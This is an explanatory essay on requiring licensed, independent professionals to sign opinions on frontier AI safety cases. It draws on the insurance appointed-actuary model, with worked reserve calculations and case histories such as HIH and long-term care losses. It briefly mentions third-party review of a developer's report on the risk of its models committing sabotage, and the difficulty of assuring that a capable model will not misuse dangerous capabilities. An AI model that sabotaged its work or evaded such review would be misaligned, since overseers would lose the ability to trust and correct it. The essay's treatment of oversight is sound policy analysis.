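# Signed opinions by licensed professionals as a way to certify AI system safety

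## What a signed professional opinion is and what it would add to a safety case

A signed professional opinion is a written judgement on a technical question by a named person with recognised competence in the field. The signer is accountable for it. A professional body can discipline a careless signer, a court can award damages, and in many professions a regulator can withdraw permission to practise. Insurance has relied on such opinions for decades. In the United States, a qualified actuary must sign a statement each year on whether an insurer's reserves (the money it sets aside to pay claims in future) are reasonable. Developers of advanced AI systems also make claims that outsiders cannot easily check, including claims about the safety of their systems. One format for these safety claims is the safety case, and the question is whether a licensed, independent professional should have to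 sign an opinion on it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why its system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies used to demonstrate safety by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s persuaded critics that a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

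*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It sketches an example for a frontier system, meaning a general-purpose system at or near the state of the art, that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the system could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results for those capabilities, a record of how experts chose the thresholds for danger, and a report by outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system misbehave. The scope allows for some later improvement, such as a year of better prompting and software tools around the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

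Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sound even for near-term systems, but it shows why assessing a safety case is difficult. Each piece of evidence supports a far more modest claim than a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, and somebody has to judge whether the results are enough to support that figure. This becomes harder as systems become more capable. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer must argue that the safeguards hold or that the model will not use those capabilities, and in 2024 Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure this reliably.

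The developer writes the safety case, usually before a major decision such as whether to release a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, which may be the company's board or a regulator. In some industries the regulator both reviews and decides. A signer would act as the reviewer, and would not write the case or make the decision.

Much depends on that review. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false comfort, since a good one is hard to write and check. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. They want every case to yield a judgement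 of how safe the system is and of how confident the assessor can be in that answer. An assessor with 95 per cent confidence should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Because full cases often run very long, they also expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" for the people who will deploy the system, explaining why it is safe and under what conditions. Safety engineering already has something close to a professional opinion, though their account does not make a licensed individual answerable for it.

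### How outsiders assess frontier AI now

Outsiders do review frontier systems, but mostly on the developers' terms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan AI and a few others as the private auditors at the time, with government institutes in Britain and the United States as the public ones. The two institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

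The same authors found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside assessments voluntarily, and only a few did so in any depth. Assessors typically worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and regulators and the public rarely saw the terms. Developers granted the access, and most assessors could only query the model as an ordinary customer would. Developers could also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and some assessors depended on them for funding. Most assessments covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting assessors back. The documents that developers published alongside a new model sometimes did not name the outside assessor.

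Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first real audits of a frontier developer. They place it at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Voluntary arrangements like this one do not require a named individual to take responsibility for the conclusion.

### Certification, accreditation and licence

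People use the word "certified" for products, firms and persons alike, and proposals for AI often blur the three.

Certification applies to a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings and not in its code. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which is not tied to a single system, and that is one reason why a safety case has to state its scope.

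Accreditation applies to an organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with a supervisory body that could revoke a firm's status if its work falls short. Several American bills take a similar approach. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026. The Act would require the largest developers to retain "independent verification organisations". Although the bill uses the language of licensing, it would license these organisations rather than individual people.

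For a signer, a licence is an individual's legal permission to do work that others may not do, while a credential is proof of competence. Canadian insurance law uses both ideas. An insurer must appoint an actuary with a particular credential, Fellowship of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, and the federal supervisor, OSFI, may disqualify or remove an actuary it finds unsuitable, as OSFI's *Backgrounder* explains. Registration is weaker than either. A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their protocols, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. From enrolment alone, the state would know who is doing audits but not whether they can do them well.

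An accredited firm can combine many kinds of expertise and outlast any member of staff, but it may keep its accreditation after a bad opinion while the people responsible move on to other work. A licensed individual who signs a bad opinion carries that record to later jobs and can lose their career over it.

### The appointed actuary

Insurance regulators require each insurer to name an appointed actuary, who gives the legally required opinion on its reserves. Policyholders pay now for a promise that may fall due many years later, and they cannot tell whether the company is setting aside enough to keep it. *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026) observes that supervisors cannot fully check either. The market corrects mistakes too slowly to help, because a shortfall in reserves can grow unnoticed for a decade, whereas a badly priced policy shows up within a year. Many people inside an insurer contribute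 to the estimate, and each could otherwise hold someone else responsible for it, so the law makes one named person responsible.

In Britain, the role of appointed actuary dates from 1973, and the Insurance Companies Act 1974 gave a new life insurer one month to appoint an actuary and fourteen days to tell the government who it was. The arrangement combined government supervision with what *The Appointed Actuary* (2014) describes as a kind of self-regulation by the actuaries' professional bodies, which developed by custom and was not fully codified. Canada created its appointed actuary in the Insurance Companies Act of 1992, according to *Designated Roles for Actuaries in Canada* (Chambers, 2012). The United States introduced its requirements piecemeal. Life insurers had filed actuarial opinions since 1975, but only because the instructions for their annual statements required it; *An Overview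 of The Status of The Valuation Actuary* (Ingraham, Rugland and Mateja, 1990) discusses a then-pending amendment to put the opinion on a statutory basis. For property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as damage to cars and buildings and liability, each state made its own choice until June 1990, when the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators agree common rules, required an actuary's opinion in every state from all but the smallest companies. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Opinions on Loss Reserves Required in All States Starting in 1990* welcomed this as a goal the profession had pursued for at least fifteen years.

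### The proposal for AI

For AI, the proposal is that before a developer releases a frontier system or makes a similarly important decision, a named individual must sign an opinion on whether the safety case supports its conclusion within the stated scope. The individual must be licensed for this work and have no financial, employment or other ties to the developer that could sway the opinion. This independence requirement is stricter than the actuarial practice it is modelled on, since many insurers have used actuaries from their own staff.

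Nobody appears to have proposed the actuarial model by name for AI safety. *Who Signs the Opinion?* concerns actuaries who sign reserve estimates produced by AI agents, not opinions on the safety of AI systems. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Why actuaries are uniquely positioned to lead AI governance* argues that the profession's habits of judgement and accountability suit AI governance, but it does not call for an appointed role.

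Brundage and colleagues come closest in substance. They want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including the parts that specialist subcontractors do. They worry that the lead auditor could otherwise be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. In a footnote, they say that signatures by lead auditors "may also be appropriate" in AI, and they cite research on financial auditing in which a signature requirement improved results. But signatures are not among their eight recommendations, and their accreditation scheme is for auditors in general, with no personal licence to sign.

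Other proposals would license the engineers who build AI systems rather than outside reviewers. Sharma (2025) would require AI engineers to hold licences before they could build commercial products, which goes further than Bryan Choi's earlier suggestion that courts might treat software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases. A licensed engineer shapes the system from the beginning, which an outside reviewer cannot do, but also judges work in which they and their employer have a stake.

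Several considerations favour an outside signer. Much of the evidence about a frontier system must stay confidential for commercial or security reasons, and interpreting it takes expertise, so the public has to rely on someone who has seen it. Developers also have strong incentives to release quickly, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to approve systems early. Someone whose livelihood depends on a licence has a reason to resist that pressure, while an employee or a contractor hoping for repeat business may not. A short signed opinion would also give boards, insurers and courts a definite statement to rely on and a person to question if it proved wrong.

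There are also serious objections. Actuaries had examinations, standards and disciplinary bodies, but frontier AI has no comparable profession, and many of the people who understand it best hold shares in the companies they would have to judge. No one is an expert in all of cyberattacks, biological weapons, model behaviour and corporate governance, so any signer would rely heavily on other people's work. An audit conclusion can also become outdated within days or weeks as a system changes, whereas opinions on reserves are only updated yearly. If the developer chooses and pays the signer, the signer may not be very independent. The Institute for Law & AI makes this complaint about verification organisations and prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which the insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

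The strongest objection is that AI lacks the established methods on which a professional opinion should rest. An actuary uses methods that other actuaries have published and used for decades, and can eventually check an estimate against the actual claims. For AI, Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the usual tests, including red-teaming, deliver "very low confidence". A signature would not fill this gap, and it may lend a weak safety case more authority than it deserves. The signer also would not learn from experience as an actuary does, because a catastrophe that the safety case puts at one in ten million a year will probably not happen even if the true probability is a thousand times higher.

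## How an appointed actuary reaches and signs an opinion

An American property and casualty insurer must file a statement of actuarial opinion with its annual accounts. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Opinions in Property/Casualty Insurance* (2003) explains that this is because the accounts are complex and their main risks are not always apparent. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) introduced these opinions in the mid-1970s after several insurers failed, and has since kept adding to the matters the signer must comment on.

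State law overrides professional standards where the two conflict. Most states tell insurers to follow the NAIC's instructions for the annual statement, whose text is in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025). For the technical work, actuaries follow the Actuarial Standards Board's standards of practice. *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense, or Other* (2024), known as Standard 36, covers the opinion, and *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), or Standard 43, covers the estimate behind it. The American Academy of Actuaries also publishes a practice note each year, most recently *Statements of Actuarial Opinion on P/C Loss Reserves (2025)* (2025). These notes offer sample wording and describe current practice, but they aren't binding.

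### Appointment

The insurer's board of directors must appoint the actuary by 31 December of the year the opinion covers. Within five business days, the company tells the insurance commissioner of its home state who the actuary is, who made the appointment and when, and that the actuary meets the qualification rules. An exhibit filed with the opinion shows whether the actuary is an employee (E) or an outside consultant (C).

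Some insurers don't have to file an opinion. A company with reserves and yearly premiums each under $1 million can file an officer's sworn statement of those amounts instead. Others can ask for an exemption for hardship, which regulators presume if the opinion would cost more than 1 per cent of the company's surplus (its assets minus its liabilities) or 3 per cent of its premiums, whichever is less. An insurer already under state supervision is also exempt unless the commissioner orders otherwise.

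### Data

The company supplies the figures. In the NAIC's model wording, the actuary states that they "relied upon data prepared by" an officer identified by name and title. The actuary then checks whether the data look reasonable and consistent, and whether they match Schedule P, the part of the annual statement that sets out claims by type of insurance and by year. If the actuary's tables add up to payments of 450 and Schedule P shows 465, the actuary should explain the difference of 15 in the supporting report.

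Regulators have had concerns about this matching. The NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) proposes more detailed instructions for the 2026 accounts. The actuary would have to match Schedule P against the data used in the analysis, not just the data the company supplied, and show that "data was neither created nor destroyed" in the process. If somebody else did the matching, the actuary would have to name that person and confirm having reviewed the work.

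### From past payments to an estimate

Standard 43 leaves the choice of method to the actuary's judgement. One frequently used method, according to Bradley's *Understanding Actuarial Methods*, is the development method, also called the chain ladder. It assumes that payments on recent claims will grow over time as payments on older claims did.

Suppose an insurer has been in business for three years and finishes paying each year's claims within three periods. The table shows its total payments so far, with the actuary's projections in the last two columns.

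| Year of the claims | Paid after 1 period | Paid after 2 periods | Paid after 3 periods | Projected total | Still to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 165 | | 181.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 120 | | | 198 | 78 |

In the second period, total payments on year 1 claims rose from 100 to 150, a growth factor of 1.5. Total payments on year 2 claims grew by the same factor, from 110 to 165. In the third period, total payments on year 1 claims rose from 150 to 165, a growth factor of 1.1.

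Year 2 still has one period of growth to come. The actuary multiplies 165 by 1.1 to get 181.5, and subtracts the 165 already paid, which leaves 16.5. Year 3 has two periods to come, so its projected total is 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198, which leaves 78. The insurer therefore needs a reserve of 16.5 + 78 = 94.5.

More than four-fifths of that sum depends on year 3, for which the actuary has only one payment figure. The factor of 1.1 comes from a single earlier year. A real analysis would draw on many more years, but the newest claims always have the shortest record, and they usually account for much of the money still to be paid.

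Under Standard 43, actuaries should consider using several methods, and explain their choice if they use only one for a material part of the estimate. A common second method is Bornhuetter-Ferguson, which starts from what the insurer expected the claims to cost. Suppose the insurer expected year 3 to cost 180 in total. The growth factors imply that 39.4 per cent of a year's claims are still unpaid after one period, which is 70.9 of the 180. Adding the 16.5 for year 2 gives 87.4, about 7 less than the first estimate. The first estimate is higher because early payments on year 3 exceeded expectations, and the chain ladder projects that excess forward while Bornhuetter-Ferguson does not.

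The actuary also has to decide whether the past is still a good guide. If the company's staff began settling claims faster in year 3, the 120 would include money that they used to pay later, and multiplying it by 1.5 would overstate the bill. Standard 43 gives a change in claims handling as one example of what to look out for, although the actuary may accept management's account of such changes unless it seems unreasonable. The assumptions should have no known significant bias in either direction. If other reasonable assumptions would change the result materially, the actuary should tell the client or employer.

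Since competent actuaries can reach different figures from the same data, the actuary may present a single estimate, a range or both. Neither standard fixes how wide the range should be. Here the actuary chooses 10 per cent either side of 94.5, or 85.1 to 104.0. If the second factor stays at 1.1, this range corresponds to a first factor for year 3 between about 1.43 and 1.57. The range of possible outcomes is wider than this range of reasonable estimates, because actual payments could grow faster or slower than these factors allow.

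### The five kinds of opinion

Management decides how much the company will hold, and the actuary compares that amount with the range. Both the NAIC's instructions and Standard 36 provide for five kinds of opinion.

| Opinion | When the actuary gives it | What the actuary must add |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The reserve is within the range of reasonable estimates | Nothing further |
| Deficient or inadequate | The reserve is below the lowest reasonable amount | That lowest amount |
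| Redundant or excessive | The reserve is above the highest reasonable amount | That highest amount |
| Qualified | The actuary cannot make a reasonable estimate of certain items, or cannot give an opinion on them | The items, the reasons, the amounts if the company discloses them, and whether the rest of the reserve is reasonable |
| No opinion | Problems with the data, analysis or assumptions prevent any conclusion | The reasons |

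If the company in the example holds 88, its reserve is reasonable because it is within the range, even though it is 6.5 below the actuary's own estimate. A reserve of 80 would be deficient, and the actuary would have to give 85.1 as the minimum. A reserve of 110 would be excessive, and the actuary would have to give 104.0 as the maximum. If year 2 included pollution claims whose cost nobody could yet estimate, the actuary could give a qualified opinion that left them out, unless they were too small to matter. If the company had lost its records for year 1, the actuary would have no source for the second growth factor and might give no opinion.

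The result can depend on the width of the range. With a margin of 5 per cent instead of 10, the range would run from 89.8 to 99.2, and the same reserve of 88 would be deficient.

An actuary who finds the reserve reasonable states that it meets the insurance laws of the company's home state, that it was calculated according to accepted actuarial standards, and that it is a "reasonable provision" for what the company still owes on claims. The actuary does not have to give the probability that 88 will be enough, and Standard 43 neither requires nor forbids measuring the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, want anyone assessing a safety case to state their confidence in the answer.

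### The risk of material adverse deviation

A reserve can be reasonable and still leave a company exposed, so the actuary must also decide whether there are significant risks that claims will exceed the reserve by enough to matter. Regulators call this the risk of material adverse deviation. The actuary first chooses a materiality standard and discloses the dollar amount and the reason for choosing it. The standard might be a percentage of the reserves or of the surplus, or the size of loss at which regulators would step in.

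The actuary then adds the materiality standard to the reserve. If the total is still within the range of reasonable estimates, Standard 36 directs the actuary to find that a significant risk exists. Suppose the insurer in the example has a surplus of 40 and the actuary sets the materiality standard at 30 per cent of it, or 12. Adding 12 to the reserve of 88 gives 100, which is below the top of the range at 104.0. A competent actuary could therefore have estimated the need at 100, and by that estimate the company would already be 12 short. The actuary has to disclose this risk while also calling the reserve reasonable.

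If the company had held the full 94.5, the total would have been 106.5, which is outside the range. The actuary could then have answered no, but could still have found a significant risk on other grounds.

The actuary's judgement affects this result too. A materiality standard of 20, or half the surplus, would have brought the total to 108 and removed the automatic finding. But widening the range to accommodate a low reserve makes the disclosure more likely. With a margin of 15 per cent, the range would reach 108.7, which exceeds 108 and would trigger the disclosure even with the standard of 20. An actuary who wants to give a weak company a clean opinion with no warning therefore has to raise the materiality standard without also widening the range, and set out both judgements in a report that the regulator can read.

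The NAIC once required a comment only from actuaries who found a significant risk. Now every actuary must state, yes or no, whether they found one. They must also describe the main risks specific to the company, and the NAIC's instructions rule out general remarks about the economy, the courts or politics, which could apply to any insurer.

### Signature, report and board

The opinion ends with the actuary's signature, printed name, employer, contact details and the date. Nine of the 52 jurisdictions in the American Academy of Actuaries' manual still require an ink signature on paper from insurers based there.

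The opinion accompanies the annual statement, which is a public document. In the example, the public would learn that the company holds 88, that the actuary considers this reasonable, that the materiality standard is 12 and that there is a significant risk of the reserve falling short by more than that. The actuary's own estimate of 94.5 would not have to appear there. It goes into a separate summary for regulators, due on 15 March and presumed confidential, which compares the reserve with the actuary's estimate or range. If earlier reserves have fallen short by more than 5 per cent of surplus in at least three of the last five years, the summary must also describe the main causes, even if each year's reserve was reasonable when the actuary signed.

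The actuarial report, which is also confidential, contains the full reasoning. One part explains the findings to managers, directors and regulators, and the other shows the analysis from the basic data to the conclusion in enough detail for another actuary to evaluate it. The report also explains how and why the estimates have changed since the previous year, and describes the actuary's role in advising the company on its reserves. It must be ready by 1 May, or within two weeks of a commissioner's request, and the company keeps it and the working papers for seven years.

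The actuary also reports to the board each year, and the minutes should record the report and whether it was given in person, online or in writing. Directors who were told that they were holding less than the central estimate can therefore hardly claim later that they didn't know.

Regulators also review the filing. In a draft of the NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026), the analyst checks whether the opinion covers the right reserves and whether its amounts match the accounts. NAIC guidance (2024) makes appointed actuaries responsible for knowing regulators' expectations as well as the formal instructions.

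### When a sound opinion is followed by a loss

Suppose that payments on year 3 claims then grow by a factor of 1.7 in their second period instead of 1.5. They reach 204, and with the last factor still at 1.1, the final total is 224.4. At the time of the opinion, the company needed 104.4 for year 3 and 16.5 for year 2, or 120.9 in all. It held 88, so the reserve deficiency was 32.9.

The change in the growth factor accounts for 26.4 of that shortfall. The other 6.5 was there from the start, because management chose to hold less than the actuary's estimate. The shortfall uses up 82 per cent of the surplus of 40. A growth factor of just over 1.75 would have used up the whole surplus.

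The actuary may have done nothing wrong. Under Standard 43, whether an estimate is reasonable depends on what the actuary knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, when making it. Both earlier years had shown a factor of 1.5. Under the NAIC's instructions, too, an opinion is "in error" only if it resulted from incorrect data or other incorrect factual information. Later events and differences between actual and projected results do not count.

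Suppose instead that a clerk had typed 120 for year 3 claims when the company had really paid 130. With the correct figure, the estimate would have been 101 and the range 90.9 to 111.1, so the actuary should have called the reserve of 88 deficient. An actuary who discovers such a mistake before the end of the year in which they gave the opinion must notify the board in writing within five business days. The company then has five business days to send the amended opinion to the commissioner, and if it does not, the actuary must notify the commissioner directly. If the company fails to provide corrected data or other support within ten business days, the actuary should immediately notify both the board and the commissioner. Actuaries who make these reports in good faith are not liable for what they say in them.

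The only warning of the 1.7 in the original opinion was the disclosure that claims might exceed the reserve by more than 12. That disclosure was correct and useful, but it did not indicate that the excess could approach three times that amount.

### Asset adequacy testing in life insurance

Property and casualty actuaries look mainly at what the company will owe. Standard 36 does not require them to examine whether the assets behind the reserves are adequate, though the law or another standard may. Life insurers make promises that can last for decades, and their ability to keep them depends heavily on investment returns. Their actuaries therefore carry out asset adequacy testing under Actuarial Standard of Practice 22. They test whether the assets supporting the reserves would cover the liabilities under "moderately adverse" conditions, which are unfavourable but not extreme.

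Suppose a life insurer must pay 1,000 in twenty years. If it can earn 5 per cent a year until then, it needs to set aside 377 today. But if it invests the 377 in a bond that pays 5 per cent for only ten years, it will then have 614 to reinvest at whatever rate it can get. At 5 per cent, the 614 will grow to 1,000. At 3 per cent, it will grow to only 825, leaving the company 175 short. The company would be short even though it calculated the liability correctly, because the bond matures ten years before the payment is due. An actuary who regards 3 per cent as moderately adverse would conclude that the company should hold more.

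A comparable test on the property insurer in the earlier example might raise the first growth factor for year 3 to 1.6. The company would then need 107.7, so with assets of 88 it would be 19.7 short. Under Standard 36, the actuary can call the reserve reasonable without running such a test. The life actuary has to choose a bad scenario and show that the assets would be enough to withstand it. This is closer to what a safety case needs, though the choice of scenario again depends on judgement.

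The two kinds of insurer overlap, because some property and casualty companies also sell long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living in old age. If a company's long-term care policies cover more than 10,000 people, the NAIC requires a separate asset adequacy test for that business.

### What the signature does not cover

Matching the data to the accounts shows that two sets of company records agree, but both may be wrong. If a manager hides unpaid claims or delays recording them, the false figures can enter both the actuary's tables and Schedule P. The NAIC's model wording contains no assurance against fraud. The actuary states that they tested the data for reasonableness and consistency, but carefully falsified data can pass that test.

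The actuary may also rely on another person's analysis for a material part of the reserves, for example where a subsidiary has its own actuary. The opinion must name that person, so readers can see that part of the work was not the signer's own. Changes the NAIC has proposed for 2026 would also require the supporting report to give the amount and percentage of the reserves involved and disclose how far the signer had reviewed the work. Under the current draft, an actuary could comply by stating that they had not reviewed it, although Standard 36 requires them to judge whether using it was reasonable.

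Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, are another source of uncertainty. An insurer may hold a smaller reserve because it expects a reinsurer to pay some of the claims. The actuary asks management about disputes and late payments, looks up the reinsurer's ratings and checks for sums more than ninety days overdue. The actuary's comments on these matters are not an opinion on the reinsurer's finances, so a reserve that looks reasonable can still fall short if the reinsurer cannot pay.

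Past data offer no guide to some events. Under Standard 43, actuaries should consider outside conditions that are generally known in their field and likely to have a material effect, but they need not consider every possible court ruling or economic shock. Their central estimate may also leave out extreme events if nobody can reliably estimate how much such events add to the expected cost. This omission is usually tolerable for an insurer's ordinary claims. But in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, the signer would have to judge just such an event, a rare one with at least 1,000 deaths.

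## When signed reserves proved too low

Holding too little in reserve is one of the most common reasons American insurers have failed. The rating agency AM Best studied 871 property and casualty insurers that became impaired over 34 years, meaning that their finances deteriorated until regulators had to act. Best identified a main cause for 562 of them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004). Deficient reserves or inadequate pricing was the main cause in 37.2 per cent of those cases, or about 209 companies. Insurance Journal's *Best’s 34-Year P/C Insolvency Study Finds Industry Remarkably Resilient* (2004) lists rapid growth second at 17.3 per cent and alleged fraud third at 8.5 per cent. Best believed that all the main causes, except perhaps catastrophes, reflected some form of mismanagement. In 2013, a Best analyst told Carrier Management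 that reserves and pricing were still the leading cause for the whole period since 1969.

More recent failures had different leading causes. Between 2000 and 2021, catastrophes were the leading cause with 28 impairments, and actual or alleged fraud came second with 25, according to *Catastrophe Losses Drove 2021 Property-Casualty Insurer Impairments*. But together they accounted for only about one in eight of the 413 insurer impairments in those years. Failures have also become rare, and AM Best (2026) counted only one in 2024.

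### What actuaries signed before the failures

Best's figures do not show how often a signed opinion was wrong, since many of these companies failed before every state required one. The American Academy of Actuaries, the actuaries' own professional body, looked at the opinions themselves in *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010), which summarises two early studies and adds a new one. Of 105 insurers that failed between 1969 and 1987, 81 had no opinion on their reserves, and actuaries had signed only 11 of the other 24. Of the 16 opinions that qualified actuaries signed for insurers that failed up to 1990, 8 contained a qualification or condition.

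Qualified opinions had almost disappeared by the time of the new study, which covered 36 insurers that became insolvent between 2005 and 2009 and 89 opinions from the five years before each failure. Only one opinion was qualified, and in the other 88 the actuary called the reserves reasonable. Actuaries more often gave a separate warning about a risk of material adverse deviation, which appeared in 43 opinions. They denied any such risk in 33 and were silent or unclear in the other 13. At some companies where the actuary had not mentioned the risk, growing claims wiped out the whole surplus within a year or two.

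Large insurers also had serious shortfalls. In 2002, the industry found that its reserves at the end of 2001 had been $23.1 billion too low, and more reserve increases followed. The table gives the Academy's figures for how much the estimated cost of older claims changed each year. A negative number means the earlier reserves had been too high.

| Year | Change in estimated cost of older claims ($ billion) | Insurers whose shortfall exceeded 10% of surplus |
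|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 23.1 | 16.8% |
| 2003 | 13.8 | 15.7% |
| 2004 | 10.1 | 11.1% |
| 2005 | 1.0 | 5.9% |
| 2006 | −6.7 | 4.2% |
| 2007 | −8.3 | 4.8% |
| 2008 | −1.8 | 5.2% |

Thirty insurers accounted for about 80 per cent of the 2002 shortfall. Best had rated 22 of them A or better. Actuaries had warned of material adverse deviation in only 12 of the 30 opinions for 2001, yet within a year 27 of the companies had a shortfall of more than 10 per cent of surplus. Nine would have been insolvent at the end of 2001 if they had recorded what their claims eventually cost.

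One of the thirty was Fremont Indemnity, which sold workers' compensation insurance. It had a surplus of $37 million at the end of 2001, and in 2002 the estimated cost of its older claims rose by $280 million. Its consulting actuary had called the reserves reasonable and had not warned of a material shortfall, but had noted in the opinion that the company's capital was below the level at which regulators may take control.

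In 2004, Mary D. Miller, an actuary at Ohio's insurance department, told a professional meeting that 99 per cent of opinions nationwide called the reserves reasonable (*Are Actuaries Hiding The Bad News?*, PropertyCasualty360, 2004). In each of the preceding three years, about one insurer in six had a shortfall of more than a tenth of its surplus. An opinion that 99 per cent of companies receive can't help anyone tell the weak ones from the strong.

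The risk warning can be uninformative too, because the actuary chooses the threshold. The American Academy of Actuaries describes two related companies whose actuary set it at 25 per cent of surplus and found no material risk year after year, although later reserve increases would have made one of them insolvent. The actuary of a large reinsurer set it at 5 per cent and gave the warning every year. Readers probably learned little from it, since a change of that size would be normal for such a company.

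### HIH

HIH was a large Australian general insurer, selling everything except life insurance. It grew quickly in the 1990s by buying other companies in Australia and abroad. In June 2000 it reported assets of A$8.3 billion and liabilities of A$7.4 billion. Arthur Andersen audited the company the following month and raised no alarm. The board put HIH into provisional liquidation on 15 March 2001. By August, estimates of the shortfall ranged from A$3.6 billion to A$5.3 billion, making the collapse the largest corporate failure in Australia's history, according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*.

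Justice Neville Owen, who led the Royal Commission into HIH's collapse, concluded that the company failed mainly because it had not provided properly for future claims, and he blamed mismanagement and a poor response to pressure (Australian Treasury, *Report of the HIH Royal Commission*, 2003). The commission did not find wholesale fraud. It attributed most of the possible wrongdoing to a wish to "paper over the ever-widening cracks" (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, *HIH Debacle*, 2003).

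HIH's reserves contained no safety margin. The company held only the central estimate, which is roughly what an actuary expects the claims to cost, and Australian rules at the time did not require more. On the June 2000 figures, the company would have had no net assets left if its liabilities had been underestimated by 12 per cent.

The law also didn't require a general insurer to get an actuary's opinion. Life insurers had long depended on actuaries, but the statutory role in general insurance was peripheral, and the regulator could call for independent actuarial advice only as a last resort, according to the Institute of Actuaries of India (2022). HIH did use an outside actuary, David Slee. AILA's *Conference issue 2014* (2014) records that the company's liquidator later described Slee as "almost an employee" who got 70 per cent of his work from HIH. HIH didn't have an appointed actuary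 in the statutory sense, so it is weak evidence against that role. It is better evidence of what can happen when a company commissions actuarial advice and is free to decide what to do with it.

The actuarial advice HIH received may have been better than the company's use of it. Graham Rogers, then president of the Institute of Actuaries of Australia, told American colleagues that the commission had examined HIH's failure to heed actuarial advice and had wondered whether anyone ever stood back and asked if the result was right. Insurance Journal's *Actuaries Address Concerns Over Professions Integrity* (2004) reports that the Australian profession responded with independent peer review of actuaries' work and more support for those who have to disclose problems.

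Investors also had a warning in 1998, when HIH's Swiss majority shareholder sold its stake. The sale document included a table showing how earlier claims had grown, which was the first public sign that HIH's reserves were too low. Investors still applied for more shares than were on offer.

An actuarial check that controlled access to cash had a much faster effect. In January 2001, HIH put part of its business into a joint venture with the German-owned insurer Allianz. HIH's share of the premiums went into a trust, and it could not draw on any excess until an actuary confirmed that the venture held more than its required reserves. The first assessment was due in May, but HIH had been relying on new premiums to pay old claims and ran out of cash before then.

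### Long-term care insurance

Long-term care policies often pay out decades after the customer buys them. The insurer cannot cancel a policy while the customer keeps paying, and it needs regulators' approval to raise the premium. It therefore has to predict how long customers will live, how many will need care, what its investments will earn, and how many customers will let their policies lapse. A lapse saves the insurer money, because the customer has paid premiums for years and will never claim.

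American insurers got most of this wrong in the same direction. Slides from IAIR (2019), an association of specialists in failed insurers, compare the original assumptions with what happened. Insurers assumed that 5 per cent of policies would lapse each year and that investments would return 8 per cent, but the actual figures were 1 per cent and 3 per cent. People also lived five to ten years longer than assumed, and the spread of assisted living homes changed how customers used their cover.

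These errors multiply. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies and will owe $1,000 on each one still in force after twenty years. If 5 per cent of customers lapse each year, 358 policies remain, and at a return of 8 per cent the insurer needs about $77,000 today. If only 1 per cent lapse, 818 remain, and at a return of 3 per cent the insurer needs about $453,000, nearly six times as much. Either change alone would raise the amount by a factor of less than three, and neither assumption looks absurd. The example leaves out deaths and the extra premiums from customers who stay, so the real gap would be smaller.

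General Electric sold much of its financial business after the 2008 crisis but kept responsibility for about 300,000 long-term care policies that other insurers had sold, according to Fox Business' *The Bad Bet That Insurers Can't Shake*. In January 2018, GE announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion and said it would pay about $15 billion into its insurance reserves over seven years. The two figures follow different accounting rules. Kansas's insurance department, the main regulator, agreed to the instalments.

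The business had tested every year whether its reserves and future premiums would cover its expected claims. In 2017, a rise in claims led it to review every assumption since the policies began and rebuild its projections from the bottom up, according to slides from GE (2018). The oldest policies dated from 1989. American life insurers file an actuary's opinion every year, so as many as 28 opinions could have covered those policies before the review. Those opinions were not necessarily bad. An actuary signing in 1995 would have seen few claims from people in their eighties, while one signing in 2010 had two decades of lapses to compare with the original assumption.

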